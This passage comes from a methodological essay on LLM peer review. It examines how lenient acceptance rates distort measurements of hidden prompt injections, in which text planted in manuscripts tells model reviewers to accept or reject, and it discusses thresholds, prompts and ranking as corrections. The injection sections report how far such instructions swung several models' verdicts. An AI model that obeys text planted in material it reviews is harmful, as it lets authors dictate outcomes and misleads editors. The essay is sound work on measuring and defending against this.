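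The instruction to fault the paper is informative because lenient models already accept most papers, so their acceptance rates can fall much further than they can rise. Mistral Medium's rate fell from 99% to 0%, which shows that injected text can determine its verdict. Its one-point rise under the favourable instruction could not have shown this. Ministral 8B's rate barely changed under the favourable instruction, but it lost more than half of its acceptances under the unfavourable one.

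Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had plenty of room to accept more papers, but the injection barely changed their acceptance rates. This may not indicate resistance, because most of their ratings weren't on the form's scale, and Keuper notes that the models unaffected by the injection were largely the ones that failed to follow the form. Qwen3 accepted more papers when told to fault them (17%) than when told to favour them (14%), so a change of a few percentage points in its acceptance rate probably has little to do with what the instruction asked for.

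How often an injected instruction turns a model's acceptances into rejections is only a rough guide to how often it does the reverse. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, ran 180 medical manuscripts through four chatbots, then gave each manuscript an instruction opposing the chatbot's clean verdict. The verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases (84%). But because the chatbots had accepted most manuscripts in the clean run, 643 of the 720 cases tested whether an acceptance would become a rejection. The other 77 tested whether a rejection would become an acceptance, which is the change a cheating author would want, and 58 of them succeeded (75%). DeepSeek-V3 had a reported susceptibility of 100%, but it had accepted 177 manuscripts in the clean run and contributed only three of those 77 cases.

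With Claude Opus 4, the instruction to reject overturned 59% of acceptances, and the instruction to accept overturned 47% of rejections. When the reviewer's prompt warned of such instructions, these rates fell to 45% and 9%. The 9% is only 3 papers out of 32, but a tester who had tried only the instruction to reject would have badly overestimated how much an author could gain.

### Ratings near the top and verdicts near zero

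A high baseline also leaves average ratings little room to rise. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) pilot-tested an instruction that real authors had put in their preprints. GPT-4o reviewed two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each. The papers averaged 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and 8.7 and 8 with it. Collu and colleagues concluded that they could not claim an effect, because the model already gave positive reviews. Two papers are also too few to show that the instruction was harmless. The researchers later reported success with their own instructions on 26 rejected papers.

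*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) had the opposite baseline. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed four versions of one urology manuscript, three of them with planted flaws, 30 times under each condition. With a neutral prompt, the models recommended acceptance in none of the clean reviews and in nearly all of the injected ones. Because the clean accept share was zero, the two measures of effect were equal, both close to 100%.

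The effect is clear, but a baseline of zero acceptances doesn't mean the models were strict. Claude 3 Haiku gave the clean manuscripts an average score of 4 out of 5. The models could recommend revisions instead of acceptance, as journals usually do with a first submission. If the researchers had counted minor revisions as favourable, the baseline might have been much higher and the measured effect smaller.

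The choice of threshold can also hide an effect. When the prompt asked for strict reviewing, GPT-4o mini's ratings rose significantly with the injection and it recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript, but its accept share stayed near zero. A tester should therefore report the change in the mean rating alongside the two verdict measures. All 30 repetitions used versions of a single manuscript, so they show how reliably the injection worked on that manuscript but give little evidence of how many others it would work on.

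### Why rejected papers tend to do better the second time

A flip rate counts only papers that the model rejected in the clean run, and some of those rejections happened by chance. Suppose a model accepts 100 papers in 90% of runs and another 100 papers in 50% of runs. A typical clean run accepts 90 of the first group and 50 of the second, and rejects the other 60. If the tester runs the same papers again with nothing changed, the model will again accept about 140, but not exactly the same ones. Of the 60 rejected papers, 9 from the first group and 25 from the second will now be accepted, which is a flip rate of 57% without any injection.

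This is regression to the mean. Papers chosen for their low scores on a noisy measure tend to be ones whose random error was negative, and a new run draws a new error. The overall accept share does not have this problem, because about 34 acceptances also become rejections.

There is a limit to how much chance can explain. If the model accepts a given paper with probability *p* in every run, it rejects the paper first and accepts it second with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over papers, this cannot exceed *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the clean accept share. Dividing by the headroom, 1 − *s*, gives

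expected flip rate in a clean rerun ≤ *s*

The strict model accepted 10% of papers in the clean run, so chance should flip at most about 10% of its rejections, but 56% flipped. The same limit for the lenient model is 91.5%, so a high flip rate alone is weak evidence that the injection worked. However, 17 of the lenient model's decisions changed from reject to accept, and none changed the other way. Chance would produce about as many changes in each direction, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of this result would be about 0.000008. Testers can only see this pattern if they run the injection on the accepted papers as well as the rejected ones.

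Li and colleagues report injection results only for papers that the model rated below 8 in the clean run, and they compare one clean review of each paper with one injected review. The table below shows some of their results and adds two columns. The limit for chance is the share of papers that scored 8 or more in the clean run. The last column is the product of the first two columns of figures, and it ignores any papers whose scores fell below 8.

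| Model and papers | Below 8 in the clean run | Of these, 8 or more with the injection | Limit for chance | Rise in share scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ICLR 2023 | 69.7% | 91.9% | 30% | 64 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, ICLR 2025 | 59.7% | 25.8% | 40% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, NeurIPS 2022 | 46.7% | 68.6% | 53% | 32 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ICLR 2023 | 26.3% | 70.9% | 74% | 19 points |
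| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ICLR 2025 | 14.3% | 65.3% | 86% | 9 points |
| GPT-5.4, ICLR 2025 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 4% | under 1 point |

GPT-4o-mini's result on ICLR 2023 is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeds the limit on NeurIPS 2022 but not on either ICLR set, although its rate is almost the same on all three. The injection probably worked on all three, but the ICLR figures alone are not enough to establish that. The limit is also higher than it needs to be, because it treats the second review as independent of the first, whereas Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where most ratings should repeat.

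GPT-5.4 rated 96% of the papers below 8 without the injection, and almost none of those reached 8 with it, which is good evidence that this instruction did not work on it. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B are much less informative. Every ICLR 2023 paper it had rated below 8 rose with the injection, but there were only about ten.

A score of 8 is also a higher threshold than acceptance. On the ICLR forms that Li and colleagues used, a 6 is already a borderline acceptance, so a paper that went from 6 to 8 counts as a success in their results even though the model had accepted it without the injection. Raising the threshold is a reasonable way to leave a lenient model's scores room to rise, provided the tester does it in advance and doesn't describe the results as rejections turned into acceptances.

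A rerun without the injection is even more important for counts of criticisms than for ratings. GPT-5.4 made fewer criticisms of 30 to 34% of the low-scoring papers when the injection was present. Reviewing the same papers a second time without it would also produce fewer criticisms of some and more of others, so that figure is compatible with the injection having no effect.

### How far ratings move without an instruction

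A clean rerun measures how much the verdicts vary when the text stays the same. An injected paper contains extra text, which might shift a rating regardless of its content. To control for this, the tester inserts a neutral sentence of about the same length in the same place and has the model review the paper again. At temperature zero, this control matters more than the rerun.

Rewriting experiments suggest how large such shifts can be. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in confident and cautious styles without changing the scientific content, then compared both versions with the originals.

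| Model | Mean, original | Mean, confident | Mean, cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
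| Qwen3-VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accept share differed by 18 points between confident and cautious wording, more than twice the effect of the injection on the invented lenient model, even though the rewording involved no instruction. Gemma 3's mean rating fell by half a point, slightly more than Sonnet's, but its ratings were so far above the threshold of 4.5 that almost none of its verdicts changed. A lenient reviewer can therefore appear stable under rewording for the same reason that it appears unaffected by an injection.

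These rewrites changed roughly 20 to 28% of the sentences, so a single neutral sentence should usually have a smaller effect, but that effect is hard to predict. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated both rewrites more than half a point below the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added emphatic words to the cautious versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores, although one might expect higher ones.

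### The order of the runs

1. Run the clean papers and calculate the headroom. If the model rejects only a handful, add papers or plan to rely on the instruction to reject. At a headroom of 8.5%, it takes nearly 1,200 papers to get 100 rejections.
2. Write down which papers the test will use and the main measure of effect.
3. Run the same papers four more times, in fresh sessions and in alternating order: clean again, with the harmless edit, with the instruction to accept, and with the instruction to reject.
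4. On the papers rejected in the first run, subtract the flip rate under the harmless edit from the flip rate under the instruction to accept. On the whole set, compare the accept shares of the same two runs, and count the papers that moved in each direction.
5. Report refusals separately. Claude Opus 4 noticed the instruction in 19 of the manuscripts that Tomazini and colleagues tested and declined to review them, which is neither an acceptance nor a rejection.

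The controls can greatly change the comparison between models. As the invented example continues below, the flip rates fall from 100% and 56% to 59% and 49%.

| Papers rejected in the first clean run | Lenient model (17) | Strict model (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the clean rerun | 6 | 9 |
| Accepted with the harmless edit | 7 | 12 |
| Accepted with the injection | 17 | 100 |
| Flips beyond the harmless edit | 10 of 17 (59%) | 88 of 180 (49%) |

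The last table lists what a tester may conclude. "Large" and "small" refer to the effect beyond that of the harmless edit.

| Clean run | Effect of the instruction to accept | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any accept share | No conclusion about the injection |
| Lenient, with only a handful of rejections | Any | Too little headroom to judge; use the instruction to reject or add papers |
| Lenient, with enough rejections | Large flip rate | The injection works, but it adds few acceptances because the model accepts most papers anyway |
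| Lenient, with enough rejections | Small flip rate | This instruction rarely rescues the papers the model rejects; it may still respond to an instruction to reject |
| Strict | Large on both measures | The injection can decide many verdicts, and the clean verdicts cannot be relied on once authors know this |
| Strict | Small on both measures | This instruction has little effect on verdicts, provided the model followed the review form; check whether ratings rose below the threshold |
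| Lenient or strict | No larger than the harmless edit | The verdicts may be unstable, but there is no evidence that the instruction matters |

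## Correcting a lenient reviewer

A conference that finds its LLM reviewer too lenient can raise the accept threshold, rewrite the prompt, or have the model rank papers instead of rating them one at a time. All three can lower the share of papers accepted, but they do much less to help the reviewer distinguish good papers from bad ones. A reviewer whose ratings hardly depend on the paper will still pick the wrong papers.

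### Moving the threshold

A *base-rate-matched threshold* is a cutoff on the model's scores that makes the model accept the same fraction of papers as the reference verdict. If a committee accepts three of ten papers, the tester sorts the papers from highest to lowest by the model's rating and puts the cutoff just below the third. The two reviewers below are invented.

| | Ratings of seven rejected papers | Ratings of three accepted papers | Cut at 6 | Matched cut |
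|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer H | 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | Accepts 10 | At 8: accepts 3 |
| Reviewer J | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | Accepts 10 | None exists |

With the original threshold of 6, both reviewers accept every paper. Raising the threshold to 8 leaves Reviewer H with three acceptances, two of which the committee also accepted. H now wrongly accepts one paper and wrongly rejects one. These two kinds of mistake are always equal in number when the threshold is set so that the reviewer accepts as many papers as the committee, because every wrong acceptance takes the place of a right one. A lower threshold suits a venue that would rather read some weak papers than lose a strong one.

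Reviewer J gave eight papers the same rating of 8, so a cut at 8 accepts all eight and a cut at 9 accepts none. The tester could draw lots among the eight for the three places. On average, 1.1 of the three winners would be papers the committee accepted, hardly more than the 0.9 expected from drawing three of all ten papers at random. A finer score, such as a percentile, can break the ties, but it helps only if it contains information that the ratings lack.

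Huang and Zhou applied matched thresholds to GPT-4o-mini in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. Of their 232 ICLR 2025 papers, the model accepted 226 at the usual cutoff of 6, while human reviewers favoured 92. Accepting only the papers that received the model's highest score reduces its total to 87, close to the human figure. According to the published figures, the human reviewers favoured 53 of those 87. The higher threshold raises kappa from 0.03 to 0.34 without changing any ratings.

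The gain was much smaller on the 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions that authors had not withdrawn, most of which were closer to the borderline. Kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, compared with 0.341 for a single human reviewer. The correction fixed GPT-4o-mini's severity, but the model still did little to distinguish the papers that human reviewers favoured from the others. The published figures imply that, at the matched cut, it accepted 44% of the favoured papers and 33% of the rest. Its accuracy was 57.7%, slightly worse than the 59.5% from rejecting every paper.

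Huang and Zhou chose each cutoff using the same papers on which they then measured agreement. They present this procedure as a way to separate how harshly a model judges papers from how it ranks them. They don't present it as ready for use, because a real venue would have to estimate the accept rate before making its decisions.

### Averaging more reviews

Huang and Zhou tested whether averaging a lenient model's ratings over several runs could be a gentler remedy. They used five new runs on the same set, and 230 of its papers had all five ratings.

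| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human ratings | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Kappa, cut at 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kappa, matched cut | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Averaging ratings over repeated runs does not help at the fixed cutoff because the reviewer's severity, an offset in the rating formula of Cortes and Lawrence, is the same in every run. Averaging partly cancels only the errors that differ between runs, so if a model rates papers two points too high, its average over a hundred runs will still be about two points too high.

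Averaging improved the ranking, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. Agreement at the matched cut shows no clear trend, but with 230 papers, kappa has a standard error of about 0.06, so a modest improvement could go undetected. Averaging is therefore worth combining with a new threshold, but it cannot replace one.

### Why a threshold expires

A threshold may carry over from one year to another if the model stays the same. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer Review*, fitted a separate threshold for each model on ICLR 2025 papers, and according to Guo's summary, these thresholds transferred to ICLR 2024. This is encouraging for a venue that can keep using one model version, but the finding doesn't cover later versions.

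Because a model update can change the share of papers accepted so much, Guo tried a separate cutoff for each model version, accepting the top 30% of papers by that version's percentile estimates. The fractions below are averages over random tie-breaks.

| | Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 56 | 60 |
| Same verdict, original ratings | 32 | 27 |
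| Same verdict, own top 30% | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| Same verdict expected by chance, own top 30% | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Papers selected by both versions | 12.3 of 17 | 13.0 of 18 |
| Change in balanced accuracy, older version | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Change in balanced accuracy, newer version | 0.00 | +0.03 |

When each version used its own cutoff, the two gave the same verdict on about 83% of papers, up from 57% for Opus and 45% for Gemini. Separate cutoffs therefore make a model update much less disruptive. But balanced accuracy, measured against the mean human rating, did not clearly improve for any of the four models, which is possible because two versions can agree on which papers are best without agreeing with people.

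The accuracy result is weak evidence either way, because human reviewers favored accepting only 12 of the 56 papers and 15 of the 60. Guo has registered the same comparison against ICLR's final decisions.

Gemini's two versions needed separate percentile cutoffs, each based on that version's own scores. Both gave a 3 to papers they placed above roughly the 60th percentile, but Gemini 3.8 Flash put the median paper at the 75th and Gemini 4 Hydrogen put it at the 56th. Guo fitted cutoffs on the original 24 papers and applied them to the new ones. This raised agreement between versions by 23 and 32 percentage points, nearly as much as cutoffs chosen on the new papers. A small set of papers is apparently enough to make two versions agree more, but it may be too small to place the cutoffs well. Balanced accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.13, though these changes too could be due to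 chance.

### Changing the instructions

You can also make a reviewer stricter by asking it to be stricter. The most detailed test of this is in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026), where DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions under ten prompts. The first five prompts added instructions step by step. The table shows four of these and two of the others. The gap is the model's rating minus the mean human rating, averaged across papers, and the spread is the standard deviation of that difference.

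| Prompt | Gap | Spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | +1.46 | 1.16 | 0.377 |
| With reviewer and ethics guidelines | +1.40 | 1.15 | 0.399 |
| With area-chair guidance as well | +0.20 | 1.15 | 0.387 |
| With past scores and an order to mark down | +0.05 | 1.18 | 0.321 |
| Critical tone | +0.75 | 1.15 | 0.403 |
| Standard tone | +1.33 | 1.13 | 0.423 |

The area-chair guidance told the model to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. With it, the average gap was 0.20 points, compared with 1.46 under the simplest prompt. The rank correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.387 compared with 0.377. That gain came before the guidance was added, and the guidance then lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.399 to 0.387.

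The guidance made the model stricter overall but no better at telling stronger papers from weaker ones. If it had helped the model judge individual papers, the model's ratings would have scattered less around the human ones, but the spread stayed at about 1.15. The tester could have got almost the same result by subtracting 1.26 from every rating given under the simplest prompt.

The next prompt supplied past score patterns and told the model to form a preliminary rating, then usually lower it by about a point, or by up to two for noticeable weaknesses. This nearly removed the average gap but gave the worst ranking of the ten prompts, so a tester who chose the prompt with the smallest gap would have chosen the worst one for ranking papers. This prompt and the area-chair prompt each changed several instructions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which sentence had the effect.

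A small average gap also doesn't guarantee a reasonable accept share, as GPT-5-mini's results under the tough prompt showed. A prompt that works for one model version may not work for another. Stating ICLR's acceptance rate, for example, left Opus 4.6 far more lenient than Opus 5.5. A threshold is easier to control because the tester can calculate exactly how many papers each cutoff accepts before using it.

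Neither remedy corrects leniency that varies between kinds of papers. Qin and colleagues rescaled each of four models' ratings to match the mean and spread of the human ratings. Rescaling keeps papers in the same order, so for accept and reject verdicts it has the same effect as moving the threshold. After rescaling, all four models still rated learning-theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than the human reviewers did, and all four overrated papers on AI's societal and ethical aspects. A single threshold would therefore be more lenient toward the societal and ethical papers than toward the learning-theory papers.

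Qin and colleagues also found that, relative to human ratings, papers with titles in the longest third received ratings 0.74 to 0.91 points higher than those with titles in the shortest third, after adjusting for other features of the papers and their authors. This association does not prove that a longer title raises a score, but an overall correction would not remove it.

### Ranking instead of rating

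A model that likes every paper may still be able to say which of two it prefers. One of the methods Huang and Zhou tested was Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every paper starts with the same rating, *R*. When papers A and B meet, the expected result for A is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

and A's new rating is *R*_A + 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win over an equally rated paper earns 16 points, and a win over a paper rated 400 points higher earns 29. Their other method, a Swiss tournament, runs a fixed number of rounds, pairs papers with similar records and scores each by its wins, ties and losses.

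The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on the full set of ICLR 2025 submissions, from titles and abstracts alone.

| Method | Calls per paper | Rank correlation | Kappa, cut at 6 | Kappa, matched cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, mean of three | 3 | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo, 25 comparisons per paper | 12.5 | 0.142 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament, 14 rounds | 7 | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

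At the fixed cut, both comparison methods look far better than separate ratings, mostly because the cut is better placed for their scores. Huang and Zhou stretched the comparison scores to run from 1 for the worst paper to 10 for the best, which puts a typical paper near the middle of the scale and well under the highest scores. When each method had its own matched cut, separate ratings did better than both, with about a quarter as many calls as Elo.

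The Swiss tournament also shows how ties can undermine a matched cut. Its cut fell within a group of 1,819 papers that had the same score. Human reviewers had put 62% of these below the threshold, close to the 59.5% for all papers, so breaking the tie was close to picking papers at random.

Comparisons corrected Llama 3.3 70B's leniency but not its poor judgment of which papers were better. On the 232 papers, Elo cut the model's average gap from 3.42 points to 0.19, but the resulting ranking correlated with human ratings at only 0.04. The average gap alone would not have revealed this problem.

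All 259,035 calls in this experiment cost only $30.37 together. Comparing full papers with a current model would be much more expensive, because 25 comparisons per paper would require the model to read each paper 25 times. If each reading cost 29 cents, as a review by Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the test by Leysen and colleagues, the total would be about $7 per paper.

A tester can also rank papers by an ordinary score, without comparing them with each other. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested the author's own reviewing platform, AIPR, this way. AIPR has a model score five aspects of a paper, then combines those scores into a total from 0 to 100. The test used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 150 were rejected, 100 were posters and 50 were orals. The decisions came out after the model's training cutoff, and Georgantas fixed the hypotheses before comparing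 any score with a decision. With GPT-5.4-mini, the scores had an AUC of 0.82.

| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected by ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 63 | 59 | 90% |
| 64 to 66 | 52 | 77% |
| 67 to 69 | 56 | 45% |
| 70 to 71 | 49 | 35% |
| 72 to 81 | 84 | 18% |

These scores rank the papers usefully but fall in a narrow range. With a cutoff of 60, the reviewer would accept at least 80% of the papers. With a cutoff of 70, it would accept 44%, including 67% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 21% of those that ICLR rejected.

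Orals made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample, a much larger share than in a normal year, but this seems to have made the task only slightly easier. From the counts of rejected papers, posters and orals in each row, the AUC is roughly 0.79 for posters against rejected papers and 0.84 for orals against rejected papers.

Most of the discrimination probably came from the model. On 100 of the papers, GPT-5.4 reached 0.87 within AIPR and 0.80 with a one-paragraph prompt asking for a score out of 100, and Georgantas could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used ICLR's own form, and their results imply a similar 0.79. However, AIPR's scores varied less between runs, typically by 0.7 points instead of 2.8.

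### What a ranking assumes about the pool

Accepting the top 30% of a ranking assumes that 30% of the pool deserves acceptance. That is reasonable for a large conference with a fixed number of places and a similar mix of papers each year. It makes less sense for a workshop with ten submissions, which would accept three whether all ten were excellent or none was. A paper's verdict also depends on its competitors, so the same paper could be accepted in one batch and rejected in another.

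A journal usually has to judge one submission at a time, so it has no pool to rank. The editor could ask the model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions, but different models give different answers. For Guo's 24 papers, the median estimate was the 75th percentile from Gemini 3.8 Flash and the 45th from Opus 5.5. Percentile estimates therefore need a fitted cutoff as much as ratings do.

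The editor could instead compare the submission with earlier papers whose outcomes are known. Huang and Zhou gave GPT-4o-mini the three most similar papers from a reference set, along with their human scores, and its average gap rose from 2.13 points to 2.51. They blame the reference set, in which no paper scored above 8 and most scored near the middle of the scale. Zhu and colleagues had more success giving their model a reference paper for each possible rating, but it still accepted 82% of papers.

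A journal's simplest option is to fit a threshold to its own past submissions, including the rejected ones, because it can then apply that threshold to a single new paper. This approach still relies on new submissions resembling the old ones. But if the journal starts to attract better papers, the model can accept more of them, which a fixed quota would prevent.

### Fitting and testing a correction

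1. Measure discrimination first. If the AUC is near 0.5, drop the model's verdict, because no threshold can make it informative. Try a finer score before giving up if most ratings are tied.
2. Choose the accept rate to match and a rule for ties, and write both down. Matching the venue's decisions and matching individual human reviews call for different rates.
3. Settle the prompt before fitting the threshold, since any later change to the wording can move the scores. Among prompts that the venue would be willing to use, prefer the one with the best ranking to the one with the smallest average gap.
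4. Fit the cut on one set of papers and test it on another. On the first set, the accept share matches the target by construction. With 200 random papers in each set, a target of 30% and few ties, the share in the second set should usually fall within about nine points of the target.
5. Report the true-accept and false-accept rates from the second set, and check the accept share in each large research field. If the gap between the two rates is near zero, drop the verdict here too.
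6. Repeat all of this for each new model version, with papers that version has not seen in training. An injection test also needs a new clean run at the new threshold, because a stricter cut gives the injection more rejections to overturn.

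## What a high acceptance rate implies for trusting automated review

A recommendation to accept a paper should hardly change an editor's view of it if the reviewer is very lenient. The editor can use the reviewer's true-accept and false-accept rates to work out how much the recommendation should count.

### What one verdict tells an editor

Call a paper good if the venue would accept it. Before the LLM reviewer reads a paper, the chance that it is good is the base rate, *b*. Of all submissions, a fraction *bT* are good and receive an acceptance, where *T* is the true-accept rate. Another fraction, (1 − *b*)*F*, receive an acceptance without being good, where *F* is the false-accept rate. Dividing *bT* by (1 − *b*)*F* gives the odds that an accepted paper is good:

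odds after an acceptance = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *T* / *F*

This is Bayes' rule written in odds. The same reasoning for rejected papers gives

odds after a rejection = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *T*) / (1 − *F*)

An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a paper is good by *T* / *F*. In the earlier example of 200 papers, *T* is 95% and *F* is 90%, so the factor is 1.06. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.45, and the probability from 30% to 31%. A rejection halves the odds and lowers the probability to 18%.

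A rejection is more informative than an acceptance because it is rarer. Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, the two probabilities must average to the base rate: 0.915 × 31.1% + 0.085 × 17.6% = 30%. Because 91.5% of papers are accepted, the probability for accepted papers has to stay close to 30%, while the probability for rejected papers can be much further from it. Rejections are also harder to measure because there are so few of them. The 17.6% comes from 3 good papers among 17 rejected ones, and its Wilson interval of 6% to 41% includes the base rate, so the rejections in this example might be uninformative too. GPT-4o-mini's six rejections in Huang and Zhou's test were more convincing, since the human scores agreed with all of them.

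An editor can calculate an upper limit on the probability that an accepted paper is good, even without separate acceptance rates for good and bad papers. That probability is *bT* / *s*, where *b* is the share of papers that are good, *T* is the share of good papers the reviewer accepts, and *s* is the share of all papers it accepts. Since *T* cannot exceed 1, the probability is at most *b* / *s*. ICLR accepted about 31% of Keuper's papers, so *b* is about 0.31. Mistral Medium accepted 99% of them, so its acceptance could raise the probability that a paper was good from about 31% to at most 31.3%. The limit is 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 94%, and 57% for GPT-5-mini, which accepted 54%.

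### Asking the same reviewer three times

Three acceptances from copies of the lenient model add little to the evidence from one. If the copies made independent errors, three acceptances would multiply the odds by 1.06³, or about 1.2, and the probability would reach 34%. If the copies always agreed, it would stay at 31%, the same as after one acceptance. Real copies fall somewhere in between, probably closer to full agreement, because they share the same training and leniency. For example, averaging five runs of GPT-4o-mini did not improve its agreement with human verdicts at the usual cutoff.

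Model reviewers from different companies may also share errors. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers of the same papers. Two accurate reviewers would also agree, so agreement alone doesn't show shared error. But if the models agreed only because their scores tracked the same quality as human scores, and both tracked it equally well, each model should correlate with single human reviewers at about 0.26, the square root of 0.49 × 0.14. GPT-5.1 did, but Claude's correlation was only 0.12. The models therefore seem to agree partly for reasons that human reviewers don't share, although 60 papers are too few to be sure.

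Other combinations of reviewers disagree widely. *Research Analysis*, an informal and undated data page, compares three AI reviewers with average scores of 2.3, 4.2 and 3.0 on a six-point scale. Their scores differed by three points or more on 49% of papers. Using several such reviewers avoids identical errors, but the verdict depends on which reviewers the venue picks and how it combines their scores.

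### Deciding, screening and ranking

An editor could use an automated review to decide on papers, screen out weak ones, rank them or give authors comments. Acceptance bias rules out using it to decide on papers. The lenient model in the example accepted 183 papers, 126 of which the venue would have rejected. Fichtl and colleagues found that all three of their models rated papers far above the human scores. They warn against using their prompts in any system that influences acceptance without further validation and safeguards.

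When a model is used for screening, the editor turns away the papers it rejects and sends the rest to human reviewers, who can still catch the weak papers it let through. A lenient model is therefore a fairly safe screen, but it saves the reviewers little work. An overly strict model saves them a lot of work but throws out good papers. For example, a strict model that accepts 20 of the same 200 papers, including 12 of the 60 good ones, rejects the other 48 good papers.

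| Used as a screen | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers turned away | 17 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Weak papers turned away | 14 of 140 | 132 of 140 |
| Good papers turned away | 3 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Weak papers turned away for each good one lost | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Rejecting papers at random would remove 2.3 weak papers for each good one lost, so the strict model's rejections are barely better than chance. Its acceptances are much more informative. Of the 20 papers it accepts, 12 are good, so an acceptance raises the probability that a paper is good from 30% to 60%. An editor could sensibly use the acceptances to pick papers for early attention, but should not use the rejections as a screen.

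In Guo's test, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 10% of random submissions. At ICLR, which accepts 27.4% of submissions, a screen that strict would reject at least 64% of the papers the venue would have accepted. Requiring a second model to agree before rejecting a paper may not help much, because four recent models in the same test all gave rejecting scores to the same six of 12 award-winning papers.

Mistakes by a strict screen are also hard to notice if nobody reads the papers it rejects. The remedy is to send a random sample of those papers to human reviewers. Of 30 papers drawn from the strict model's 180 rejections, about eight would be good, which is enough to reveal the problem.

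A lenient reviewer can still be useful for ranking papers, because ranking doesn't depend on how harsh the reviewer is. If the editor rejected every paper that the lenient model rated 6 or lower, that would remove half of the weak papers and a quarter of the good ones. The ratio would still be 4.7 weak papers for each good one, but the editor would remove five times as many weak papers.

The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes how Oded Rechavi and his company, QED Science, used AI to score 57,455 preprints for originality and validity and pick out the top 1%. Nearly 3,000 of the preprints that the team used for validation had since appeared in journals, and those with higher scores tended to be in higher-ranked journals. But a correlation across thousands of papers doesn't show that the tool chose the top 575 or so correctly, and some low-scoring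 papers appeared in leading journals. The validation also comes from the company that makes the tool. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist who was not involved, thought the score might be an interesting substitute for journal rank but said that nobody should use it to evaluate careers.

### Comments can be useful when verdicts are not

A reviewer that accepts every paper may still find a real error in each of them. The accept threshold doesn't affect the reviewer's comments, so it can't be used to judge their quality. That requires other measures, such as how many of the criticisms are correct and whether authors find them helpful. The most favourable evidence for automated review comes from measures like these.

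The largest trial was at AAAI's 2026 conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that the system finished within a day and cost less than $1 per paper. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews, some AI and some human. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria, but found them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

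54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written, so the percentages may not represent everyone at the conference. A separate test that used planted weaknesses is less open to that problem. The AAAI system caught 64% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model.

The trial didn't test how well AI reviewers make accept decisions. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewers. The chairs could read them when deciding, but every paper in full review had one, so there was no comparison group for measuring whether they changed any outcomes. Only 14% of the committee members and chairs who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. The most common complaint in the written feedback was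 that the reviews poorly judged novelty, significance and impact, which are much of the basis for an accept decision.

Verma notes that AAAI built its system on GPT-5, which accepted about two thirds of the ACL manuscripts in his study with Landrum. The same model can write comments that researchers value even though it accepts too many papers for a conference to follow its verdicts. The two results come from different systems, because AAAI added several stages of checking to the model, but AAAI's decision to leave out scores still seems sensible.

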